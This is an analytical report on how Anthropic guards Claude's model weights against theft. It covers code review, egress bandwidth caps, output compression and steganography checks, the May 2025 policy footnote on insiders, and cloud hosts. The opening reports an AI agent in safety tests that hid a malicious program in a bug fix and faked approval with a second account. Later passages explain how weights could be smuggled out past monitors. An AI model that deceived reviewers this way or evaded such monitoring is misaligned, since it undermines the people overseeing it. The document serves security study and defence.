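AI agents can now attempt this kind of attack themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a case from July 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the models without their normal safeguards. An agent offered an open-source project a real bug fix with a malicious program hidden inside, then used a second account to fake approval for the change. An outsider cannot simply register a second employee account at Anthropic, but a company that uses open-source libraries also depends on how carefully their maintainers check who approves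 changes.

Anthropic uses Claude in code review mainly to save time. Engineers often make small corrections after a colleague has approved a change. Having the colleague review the change again guards against an engineer adding something harmful after approval, but it slows work down. In May 2025, Anthropic said Claude was helping to re-review such minor updates and other routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. It gave no figures for how often Claude catches malicious changes, which an attacker would have good reason to disguise as minor and routine.

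By February 2026, a Claude model was also checking proposed changes for obvious security flaws and for differences between a change's stated purpose and its actual effect. Automated tests checked, for example, that two machines could not communicate if they were not supposed to. Humans still reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases, but these contained only some of Anthropic's research code. The rest could affect the risk of theft if it runs on machines that can access the weights.

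### Which plans became reported measures

Anthropic described its October 2024 list as non-binding and said many of the listed controls were already in place, without specifying which. Its May 2025 report confirms some of them.

| Planned in October 2024 | Reported in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Temporary access to the weights with a second person's approval | In place |
| Research tools with no direct access to the weights | Not mentioned |
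| Only approved software on every device | In place on "Anthropic devices" |
| No access for devices that miss critical updates | Device health monitoring in place; the penalty not mentioned |
| Laptops from vetted manufacturers | Purchases from a restricted list of vetted vendors |
| A full inventory of software components | Expected by the standard, but not described as in place |
| Scanning of outside libraries | In place |
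| Provenance records for software packages | Signature verification in the build pipeline, using SLSA |
| Decoys, including fake weights | Honeypots in place; fake weights not mentioned |
| Regular sweeps of offices for surveillance devices | Office security and monitoring in place; sweeps not mentioned |

A missing item may still exist. Anthropic would have good reason, for example, not to confirm that some of its weight files are fake.

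Only the fake weights and the research tools in the table are specific to AI. Banks and technology companies have used most of the other controls for years, so their general strengths and weaknesses are well known. Outsiders cannot tell how completely Anthropic applies them. A single exempt laptop or an account with forgotten permissions can let an attacker get around a control that works everywhere else, and Anthropic has not published a count of its exceptions.

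## Limiting how fast data can leave

An attacker who gets past the access controls still has to copy the weights out of Anthropic's systems. Egress bandwidth controls, which cap outgoing traffic, are meant to slow that copying, and security systems can block traffic that looks unusual.

A cap like this does little to protect most secrets. Passwords, designs and source code are small files that get out quickly even over a slow connection. Weights are large enough for the cap to matter, because nobody can copy a file out faster than this:

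time = size ÷ permitted rate

The table assumes one terabyte of weights, or eight trillion bits, because the real size of Claude Opus 4 is not public.

| Permitted rate | 1 terabyte of weights | 10 megabytes of source code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Under a hundredth of a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | Under a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 80 seconds |

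If a company's legitimate outgoing traffic is small, it can set a cap that hardly affects its work but stretches a theft from minutes to months. The time needed grows in proportion to the model's size. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote of "multi-terabyte model weights", which would at least double these times. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can shorten them by compressing a model before sending it.

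The delay is only useful if someone is watching, because otherwise a thief can wait for the transfer to finish. If Anthropic's staff had a 5% chance each day of noticing a transfer in progress, a thief who needed 22 hours would finish undetected about 95% of the time, while a thief who needed 93 days would do so less than 1% of the time.

### The traffic that has to leave

Anthropic can't set the limit close to zero because it sells access to Claude, and every answer has to leave the environment that holds the weights.

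Suppose the model produces a million tokens a second across all its customers, and each token takes up four bytes as text. Its answers then total 32 megabits a second. Anthropic has not published its traffic, but a million tokens a second is realistic for a large AI company. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 analysis for Redwood Research, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, cites a figure of around 100 billion words a day for OpenAI, or more than a million words a second.

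At 32 megabits a second, a terabyte takes about three days to send. Any limit high enough to serve customers would therefore let a thief steal a terabyte in about three days, if the thief could use all the capacity. In practice a thief can't, because customers would stop getting answers. A thief who took a tenth of the capacity would need about a month. But customer traffic rises and falls during the day, so Anthropic has to set the limit above the average, which leaves spare capacity that a thief could use at quiet times.

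Small leaks are also hard to detect with a single limit on total traffic. An extra megabit a second adds only 3% to the 32 megabits of answers, which is easy to miss in daily fluctuations. On a connection that engineers use to administer the servers, which might normally carry a tenth of a megabit a second, the same addition would increase traffic elevenfold. With separate limits for answers, administration, logs and backups, a company can set most of them very low and notice small changes.

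Groups of machines need limits as well, because a thousand servers that may each send one megabit a second can together send a gigabit a second, enough to move a terabyte in a little over two hours. Some legitimate transfers, such as sending a new model to another data centre, are as large as a theft would be. Anthropic has to let these through without leaving a permanent high-bandwidth channel that a thief could use.

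### What Anthropic had in place

Anthropic's bandwidth control was still preliminary in May 2025, and the benefit the company reported at that point was a side effect. To set limits, it had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, and this had helped its detection and response. That is plausible, since recognising unusual traffic requires knowing what normal traffic looks like.

Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic did not say the limits were already that low. In its February 2026 report, it still listed the bandwidth control first among its notable security measures, but claimed only that the control makes large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable".

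Anthropic has not disclosed the permitted rates, which environments they cover or what exceptions exist. It also hasn't said whether hardware or software enforces them, although RAND asks for hardware enforcement at SL4. Anthropic has good reason to keep the rates secret, because a thief who knew the alarm threshold could stay just below it. Coverage matters more to an outsider judging the control, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights in an environment without a limit. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic said that it was still working on the coverage and maturity of its security controls. Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence, even roughly, how long it would have taken to copy the weights out on the day of the release.

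### Making ordinary answers smaller

To lower the limit without cutting off customers, a company has to send fewer bits per answer. Greenblatt asked how far a company could reduce them. If all the data leaving a model's servers over its working life were smaller than the weights, a thief could not copy all the weights over the network, even with full control of the servers.

Greenblatt thought this might be possible for a company's most capable model. Under a well-known rule for training efficiently, a company trains a model on about 20 tokens per parameter (weight). If customers wanted far more tokens than that from the model, the company would probably have done better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected a model to handle at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer. Many of those tokens are prompts, which don't have to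 leave the data centre. The company can also keep discarded drafts inside, and often the model's intermediate reasoning.

The company can compress the answers that must leave by using a weaker model whose loss it could tolerate. Copies of the weaker model run on both sides of the boundary. Inside, the strong model generates an answer, and the weaker model predicts each token of it. Arithmetic coding gives likely tokens very short codes, so the inner machines send almost nothing where the weaker model predicted well. Outside, the other copy makes the same predictions and uses the codes to rebuild the answer for the customer.

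The table applies this to the example of a million tokens a second and one terabyte of weights.

| Bits sent per token | Outgoing rate | Sent in a year | Time to move 1 terabyte at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (plain text) | 32 megabits a second | 126 terabytes | 3 days |
| 1 | 1 megabit a second | 3.9 terabytes | 93 days |
| 0.1 | 0.1 megabits a second | 0.4 terabytes | 2.5 years |

A year of answers takes up less space than the weights only at 0.1 bits per token. Greenblatt thought this figure plausible but optimistic. In an experiment for the same analysis, Fabien Roger trained a small model to imitate a larger one and got below one bit per token, though reaching 0.1 seemed to require further measures.

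Later work on real conversations gave a similar result. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot conversations to 9% of their original size without losing any information, or somewhat over one bit per token. They did this by adding small modules to the weaker model, each trained on one topic such as code or fiction. Without the modules, the conversations shrank only to 18%. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic.

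So published methods support roughly the middle row of the table. Copying the weights would take about three months instead of three days, but the servers would still send out several times the size of the weights each year. The methods are also hard to engineer, because the two copies of the weaker model have to make exactly the same predictions, and AI chips don't always give identical results for identical inputs. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a tiny mismatch can grow until the outer copy can no longer decode the answer.

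The same paper tests a much harsher limit, under which a strong model, Claude Opus, can send only ten yes-or-no answers to a small one, Claude Haiku. Haiku drafts a solution to a problem and writes ten questions about it. Opus answers each with one bit, and Haiku revises its draft. Ten bits is 0.06% to 0.4% of the size of a full answer from Opus. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% in easier problem sets and 7% to 38% in harder ones.

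Haiku made most of that improvement without Opus. When it answered its own questions, it solved 19% of the school maths problems, against 23% with Opus's help, and 36% of the programming tasks, against 38%. Opus could also refer to the correct solution when it answered, which it could not do with a real customer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using the method for the most capable models, with a smaller model writing the text that customers see. On these results, many customers would get noticeably worse answers.

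Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent anyone from getting the weights out without defeating a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that limits and compression would at least be a useful line of defence. He says he is not a security expert, and these personal estimates depend heavily on traffic figures that only AI companies have.

### Checking what the answers contain

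A thief who controls the servers that generate the model's answers could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, a technique called steganography. The volume of traffic would stay normal, so a bandwidth alarm wouldn't go off.

In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Adam Karvonen proposed using a language model to score outgoing text and flag anything to which it assigns a very low probability, such as a long string of random characters. But a careful attacker can hide data in text that reads naturally, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

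Their own method checks whether the model could have written the answer. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the company can record. If the company runs the same model again with the same prompt and seed, it should get nearly the same answer. The system logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, protected server repeats a random sample of the work and flags tokens that the model should not have chosen. This takes less computing than writing the answer did, because the server can check all the tokens at once.

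The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently. In the paper's experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. A thief who wants to avoid being flagged can hide data only in the choice of token at those positions.

The researchers tested this on four openly available models, using 500 prompts from real users. On the largest, with 30 billion parameters, the check limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to carry data, with a false-positive rate below 1%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. In the example of 32 megabits a second, the same slowdown would lengthen the theft from three days to more than a year and a half.

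These figures assume the thief has not also taken over the checking server or its logs, and has no other way to send data out. A thief skilled enough to control the servers that run the model might manage both, so the researchers suggest isolating the checking server, almost completely if necessary.

They also argue that a leak lasting months or years may be harmless, since the stolen model could be worthless by the time the thief has all of it. This makes sense if the thief is a commercial rival. It is less reassuring for the danger ASL-3 is meant to address, because a model that can help a beginner make a weapon can still do so after better models come out.

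Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors works, has since built such a system. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that a prototype was running on production traffic and checking that outputs came from a particular set of weights. The company had also started cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which had already exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic did not say how much traffic the prototype checks or how much hidden data could still get past it.

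### Thefts that a bandwidth limit does not slow

A bandwidth limit applies only to network connections, so someone could still quickly carry a terabyte out of a data centre on a storage device. Greenblatt still thought forcing thieves to do this would be a big win. A remote attacker would then need a person in the building, where guards and searches can stop that person, though in a rented data centre the guards work for the host company.

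An intruder can also run the model on Anthropic's own machines, without being monitored, instead of stealing the weights. Only the model's answers then have to leave, and they are far smaller than the weights. Redwood Research considers this much less bad than a full theft but still a serious problem. An intruder loses this access when the company finds them, but would keep a stolen copy.

Customers can try to imitate a model through its normal service, without breaking in. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes attackers who work out approximate weights or details of the architecture from a model's responses, and others who train a new model on its answers. A cap on total traffic doesn't prevent this, because it has to let the model's answers through. Limits on each customer's use are more relevant. The model's refusals may also help, because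 a copy trained on its answers learns little about subjects the model won't discuss.

### Towards isolated networks

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep the weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. It saw the bandwidth control as preparation for this step. A company that has mapped and reduced its outgoing traffic knows what would stop working if it cut the connection.

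A full air gap suits storage and some research better than a public service, because a model that serves customers has to receive prompts and return answers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) combine isolation with a bandwidth limit in their proposed requirements for RAND's highest security level. They put the weights in small enclaves inside an airgapped network and use hardware to cap the data that leaves each enclave. The cap should hold even if an attacker defeats the other protections. Larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media. Like Greenblatt's proposal, the design depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave. It also takes years to prepare, because a company has to plan buildings and order hardware long in advance.

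In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, run some of its work in them to measure the lost productivity, and begun putting the necessary controls into production. It planned to deploy systems that run its models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not include equally strong physical security, although isolation makes physical theft more attractive. In its October update, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals for July 2027.

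## Employees who can reach the weights: the exclusion of 14 May 2025

Two-party control and bandwidth limits can also hinder theft by Anthropic employees. But on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic rewrote a footnote in its policy so that the ASL-3 Security Standard no longer required protection against any employee who could get access to systems that process the weights.

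### The footnote before and after

The main text of the standard stayed the same between Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Both list "internal employees" among the attackers Anthropic must withstand, and each has its own footnote limiting what that term means.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
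|---|---|---|
| In scope | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |
| Definitions | None | Basic and sophisticated insiders differ in their access to systems that process weights |
| Promised improvements | During preparations for ASL-4 | During preparations for higher security levels |

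Version 2.1 explicitly put insiders out of scope only if they were both compromised by a government and highly sophisticated, whereas version 2.2 puts them out of scope if they meet either condition.

The change is small for state-compromised insiders, whom a government has recruited, coerced or planted, because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded states that target Anthropic through "insider compromise". The change is larger for employees who steal for themselves, for a cause or for a criminal group.

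"Sophisticated" also has an unusual meaning in the new footnote. Anthropic defines a basic insider as someone with neither standing nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Skill plays no part in either definition, as three invented employees show:

- An accountant finds software flaws as a hobby and could probably break into a poorly defended server, but has no access to the systems that process the weights. The accountant is a basic insider, so Anthropic has to withstand an attack from them.
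- A researcher has never hacked anything but can ask for two hours' access to the weights. The researcher is a sophisticated insider and out of scope.
- A receptionist has no access and no technical skill, but a foreign intelligence service pays them to plug in a device. The receptionist is a state-compromised insider and also out of scope.

The two definitions overlap if read literally. On a day when the researcher has no permission, they fit the definition of a basic insider because they lack access, and also that of a sophisticated insider because they can request it. Anthropic presumably meant the exclusion to apply, since otherwise the words about requesting access would have no effect.

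Anthropic did not update the policy's summary to reflect the change. The summary still describes the ASL-3 Security Standard as protection against "non-state attackers", a group that would include a researcher who steals the weights for money.

### Two-party control and the people it governs

Two-party control requires a second person to approve each request for the weights, and it applies to "any employee needing access to model weights". These employees are sophisticated insiders under version 2.2, so Anthropic applied one of its main controls to people its standard no longer required it to guard against.

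The control is consistent with the exclusion. Anthropic justifies the control mainly as protection against the compromise of one user's account, which an outsider could bring about, but a dishonest researcher also has to get past it. The control stays in place when the researcher is excluded from the standard, but Anthropic no longer has to show that its defences are good enough to stop the researcher.

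In October 2024, Anthropic also listed planned measures aimed specifically at insiders, including several clearance levels for staff, separate compartments for different kinds of sensitive material, and training on insider risk. It also planned simulated insider attacks by outside testers and an insider threat programme that would encourage employees to report risks. Its May 2025 report confirms that permissions depend on an employee's role and that Anthropic ran simulated attacks, but does not mention the insider threat programme. In the shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic promised to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats".

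The new footnote leaves some attacks hard to classify. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic included attackers "coercing employees to assist in attacks" among the threats it had considered. If a criminal gang threatens a researcher's family until the researcher copies the weights, the gang is in scope but the researcher, as a sophisticated insider, is not. The policy has no rule for whether to classify the attack by the gang or by the researcher, and the same problem arises if the gang offers a bribe.

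### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its policy updates page and referred readers to the change log, where it gave one reason for each of the two capability thresholds that require ASL-3 security.

For CBRN-3, the weapons threshold, Anthropic made this exclusion partly because it judged that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people an unguarded model. It also says that the employees who might be able to steal a model are too few to make much difference to the risk.

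A model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold when it can automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic argues that the main threat at this threshold, sabotage by the AI itself, generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

The comparison with jailbreaks is no reason to treat employees differently from other thieves. If theft adds little to the danger, it adds little whoever the thief is, yet Anthropic still requires strong protection against criminal gangs. Only the argument about numbers is specific to employees, and its strength depends on how many people have access and how likely each is to steal. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the yearly chance of a theft is about 1% with 100 such people and nearly 10% with 1,000.

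The reason for AI R&D-4 has a similar weakness. If the main threat at that threshold is sabotage, it is unclear why Anthropic requires a standard whose stated aim is to prevent theft. Part of the answer may be that the same controls help against both. An AI agent working with an employee's permissions has many of the same opportunities as a dishonest employee, and requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions limits both. But that is a reason to keep strong insider controls at that threshold rather than relax the requirement.

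Anthropic also needed a different justification for excluding insiders than for excluding other groups. It excludes states that target it, for example, because the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning doesn't apply to a disgruntled researcher, who may know nothing about weapons, or to anyone the researcher might give a copy to.

In November 2025, an Anthropic employee suggested a further reason for the exclusion in the comments on Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a LessWrong post about cloud providers. The employee argued that stopping people with authorised access is hard, and that adding this to the standard would bring limited benefit because a company already has selfish reasons to keep that group small and well vetted. This is reasonable, since Anthropic could lose a very valuable product in a leak. But the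 harm to everyone else could be much larger than Anthropic's commercial loss, so self-interest may not lead it to spend enough on preventing a leak.

The same employee said that the main concern at this level of capability was individuals or small groups of terrorists, and that security needed to be good enough to stop "most opportunistic attackers". Anthropic describes its lower standard, ASL-2, in almost exactly those words. The comment was informal and doesn't change the policy, but it suggests that at least one person at the company considered ASL-3's formal aim stricter than the threat required.

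Vetting also becomes harder when a company relies on people it doesn't employ. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in spring 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological weapons material. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

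Nobody took any weights, and the contractors were permitted far less access than an Anthropic researcher has, so the case provides little evidence of how often trusted staff would steal a model. It does show that people with some legitimate access went looking for more, and that Anthropic learned of this only when an outsider told it.

### How many people the exclusion covers

Ryan Greenblatt, who did not work at Anthropic and had proposed upload limits as a defence against theft, criticised the change on 23 May 2025, the day after the release. His first objection, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (Greenblatt, 2025), was that nobody outside the company knew what share of its employees the new footnote excluded. Anthropic had not explained what it meant by "systems that process model weights".

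He guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work with the weights other than through a trusted, tightly restricted interface. That could be a large share of the technical staff. On that reading, researchers would remain basic insiders if they could only send questions to a model through such an interface, but not if they could run their own code on the machines that hold it.

The policy's wording supports a broad reading of "sophisticated insider". Every server that answers customers' questions processes weights, so an administrator with standing access to those servers is a sophisticated insider even without permission to open the weight files. The definition also counts everyone who can request access, a number that two-party control doesn't reduce, although it does reduce how many people have access at any moment.

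Anthropic's change log suggests the opposite, since it refers to a "relatively small number" of employees. But that phrase describes people who might be capable of stealing a model, and Anthropic may not think everyone covered by its definition could do so. Research tools that give staff no direct access to the weights could also keep the number down, if Anthropic has built the ones it planned.

The discussion in November 2025 made the meaning of "sophisticated insider" less certain. Habryka, another outsider, had asked several people how many sophisticated insiders they would expect from reading the policy, and reported guesses of about 50 to 100. The Anthropic employee gave no figure, but thought most people who fit the definition worked at Anthropic and not at its partners. The employee had taken the term to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know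 why the policy refers to systems instead, "even after asking around".

Anthropic has to protect the weights against the server administrator under the employee's reading, which counts the administrator as a basic insider, but not under the written definition. The employee's narrower exclusion would make the standard stronger, but it does not bind the company. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. The employee said they would argue for a clarification or revision.

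The question remained relevant because Anthropic kept its commitment to ASL-3 protections when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the commitment applies at the chemical and biological weapons thresholds regardless of what competitors do. How much protection the commitment provides depends partly on which attackers ASL-3 covers.

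### Outsiders who use an employee's access

Criminals commonly break into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Greenblatt therefore doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against organised cybercrime if it did not have to protect against its own employees.

Under the policy's text, the standard would have failed if a criminal gang stole the weights through a researcher's hacked laptop. Criminal groups remain in scope, with no exception for those that use a stolen account. The new footnote concerns the risk from insiders who attack the company, and the researcher in this case is a victim of the attack.

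Greenblatt's practical point is stronger. Once intruders control a researcher's account, many of the remaining obstacles are those a dishonest researcher would face. Suppose intruders have a one-in-five chance of taking over any given researcher's laptop, and a dishonest researcher would have a nine-in-ten chance of stealing the weights. If the intruders do as well with the laptop as a dishonest owner would, each attempt has an 18% chance of success. Across ten researchers, with no detection in between, they have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. If better controls cut the dishonest researcher's chance to one in ten, the intruders' chance across all ten falls to about 18%.

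The example overstates the connection somewhat, because intruders have disadvantages that the laptop's owner doesn't. They may need to run unapproved software, which could trigger an alert, they may not know which files are decoys, and they can't talk to the approver in person. A company could therefore be well protected against hacked accounts and still vulnerable to the employees who own them. But Anthropic would need evidence for that difference, and it has not published any.

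The exclusion may also make it harder for staff to notice weak security. Greenblatt pointed out that a security-minded employee can judge a company's defences by considering how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Under version 2.1, a researcher who found an easy way to steal them had grounds to report a possible breach of the policy, and Anthropic had promised a way to report anonymously. Under version 2.2, the company can reply that the researcher is out of scope, so the researcher would have to show that a hacker could use the same method.

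### Where stolen weights could go

Anthropic's argument about CBRN-3 concerns people who want to use a model to make weapons. Greenblatt replied that thieves may have other motives. As models become more valuable, people will have more reason to steal them for profit, and a copy stolen for profit could still spread widely. That copy could also become more dangerous as people find better ways to draw out its abilities.

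In the policy, Anthropic accepts part of this. When it tests whether a model is safely below a threshold, it must assume theft is possible and test versions without safety training. It also leaves a margin in case someone steals the model in the months after testing and improves it until it crosses a threshold.

The small number of employees who could steal a model is also less reassuring if one of them might post the weights online, because a single leak would give anyone access to them.

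On AI R&D-4, Greenblatt objects that a model able to do an entry-level researcher's work could speed up AI development considerably, because it would be fast, cheap, and better than people at some tasks. The risk would rise if a less careful company or a hostile group obtained it. Anthropic's change log covers what such a model might do inside Anthropic, but not what others might do with a stolen copy.

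This objection had little bearing on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic placed under ASL-3 because of weapons risks. It became more pressing in February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Greenblatt also argued that ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, which is a larger question about nation-state attackers.

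He conceded that the case for the change was better for weapons. He had some sympathy for the view that security isn't very important at CBRN-3, and did not think a temporary period of weaker security for Claude Opus 4 mattered very much. He also thought that most other AI companies had worse safety policies. His main complaint was that Anthropic had lowered a requirement just before having to meet it.

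### Whether Anthropic had been in compliance

The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic might have been violating its policy until 14 May. Both versions of the policy require ASL-3 security once the company cannot show that a model is safely below the relevant threshold. Greenblatt worried that the measures Anthropic had ready met the new security requirement but not the old one, because he saw little other reason for the change.

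The policy lets Anthropic use temporary measures if it cannot put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, but the company has to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve measures that are quicker or simpler. Anthropic's example is storing the weights in an isolated network used for nothing else. The two executives have to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If no temporary measure is adequate, Anthropic has to delete the weights. Until it meets the security standard, it also has to pause the training of any model that is at least as capable.

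Falling short of the old standard for a few weeks would therefore not have been a breach if Anthropic had temporary measures that gave "the same level of assurance" as that standard. Before 14 May, the standard covered "most insider risk", so temporary measures that ignored employees with access would probably not have been enough.

Greenblatt listed several ways Anthropic could have stayed compliant. It might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. It might also have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed. Either would fit the rules on temporary measures. Another possibility was that a late security assessment revealed a weakness, which Anthropic covered with temporary measures until the amendment. Greenblatt thought a company should not depend on last-minute assessments for compliance.

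He also mentioned that Anthropic might not have decided until after 14 May that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. That would have left at most eight days before the release. He hoped this was not the explanation, and said it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until the requirement was lower.

By Anthropic's account, the decision could have come late without any deliberate delay. Anthropic says that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it chose to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model before knowing whether that model would need them. It was still evaluating whether they were necessary on the day it released Claude Opus 4. If the formal assessment was unfinished on 14 May, the requirement might not yet have applied. However, Anthropic wrote in the same report that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", the finding that triggers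 the requirement. It did not say when it reached that conclusion or describe its insider controls at the time.

Another possible innocent explanation, which Greenblatt did not list, is that Anthropic never intended to cover employees with access to the weights and changed the footnote to make that clear. The change log gives this some support. Anthropic writes there that version 2.1 "explicitly" excluded only one kind of insider, so it may have excluded others implicitly. "Most insider risk" is also a vague promise, but a reader of version 2.1 could hardly have guessed that "most" left out every employee who could request access to the weights.

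Anthropic had the power to make the amendment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version before it takes effect. It posted a change log and a marked-up comparison, and Greenblatt gave it credit for this, though he called the change quiet. In the report it published with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stated that sophisticated insiders were out of scope but did not mention that it had excluded them the week before.

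In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to follow the policy in several ways during the policy's first year, including by finishing a set of evaluations three days late. Its page of policy updates contains no similar admission about insider security in May 2025. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic complied, because the company decides which cases to publish.

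## Weights held in other companies' data centres

Other companies own some of the machines that hold Anthropic's model weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own cloud customers. Employees of these three companies repair the servers and decide who may enter the buildings.

### Why the hosts need a copy

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four places where customers could use its main models in February 2026: its own direct service, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. Amazon and Google already offered Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Microsoft joined them after a deal in November 2025. A business that keeps its data with one of these companies can use Claude there without sending the data to another supplier. Anthropic gains customers and the use of chips it would otherwise have to buy or rent.

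The hosts' machines can't run Claude without decrypted weights. To produce an answer, an AI chip multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the customer's prompt, which requires their decrypted values. Methods exist for calculating with data that stays encrypted, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), they are not yet mature enough for large AI models. The decrypted weights therefore have to be in the memory of a machine in the host's building while Claude is answering.

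### What Anthropic requires of the hosts

Version 2.2 of the RSP requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the ASL-3 criteria in third-party environments (other companies' systems in which the models run), even those "that may have a different set of safeguards". The same standard therefore applies when the weights are held in another company's data centre. But the requirement is only to document this, and Anthropic has not published the documents.

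In its May 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that partners must have security controls equivalent to its own, and named nine:

- multi-factor authentication
- code review by more than one person
- permissions based on each employee's role
- integrity checks, which detect altered software
- logical separation, which uses software to keep customers apart on shared equipment
- protection against insider threats
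- audit logs
- penetration testing, in which hired experts attack the system
- approval of access to deployed models

Large cloud companies sell most of the nine items on Anthropic's list for partners to their own customers, so Anthropic probably demanded little that was new to them. The list has rough counterparts to two of Anthropic's four main measures, two-party control and change management, but none to bandwidth limits or binary allowlisting. Anthropic introduced the nine items with the word "including", so partners may have to do more. If a host does not limit outgoing data, a thief can avoid Anthropic's own limits by stealing the host's copy of the weights.

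Anthropic also listed attacks on cloud providers among the threats it had considered. It did not mention attacks by cloud providers.

### Habryka's argument that Anthropic was in breach

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took up that possibility in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he argued as follows:

1. Anthropic promises to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and it makes no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
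2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep weights that need ASL-3 security in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies backed a theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably in breach of its policy.

The hosts may fall under the exclusion for about ten non-state actors with a state's resources and the ability to build novel zero-day attacks. Habryka and several people he consulted thought it didn't apply, partly because a host would not need such an attack to steal from its own building. But the exclusion depends on what an actor can do, not the method it uses. Google's Project Zero team looks for zero-days, and all three hosts are richer than many governments. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion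 also fits Google, which has its own leading models and would gain little extra ability to do harm by stealing Claude. Habryka's other objection is harder to answer. If these three companies are on the list, many others with similar skills should be too, and the total would exceed ten.

Habryka inferred that many data centres hold a copy of the weights, because customers can use Claude in many of the regions into which cloud companies divide their networks. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras there, or entry logs that the host could not alter. Even with both, Anthropic could hardly confirm that the cameras covered the right machines. The host could also secretly send a new copy of the weights to a machine other than the one Anthropic expected.

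The most technical part of the argument is the claim that a team could then extract the weights. Software normally stops one program from reading another's memory, but someone with physical access to the machine can attack the hardware. Habryka called it extremely difficult to protect a server's memory against a person with unlimited physical access. He pointed out that Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs described the necessary protections, and that most of them were not standard practice. He also took the paper's timing and framing as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet have them. That is weak evidence, because companies often publish designs for systems they hope to build later, and Anthropic might have negotiated protections that ordinary customers don't get.

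### How likely and how serious the theft would be

Habryka thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of this, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's emissions-cheating scandal. These are personal guesses, but his argument doesn't depend on them, because Anthropic promised protection against certain groups whether or not they were likely to attack.

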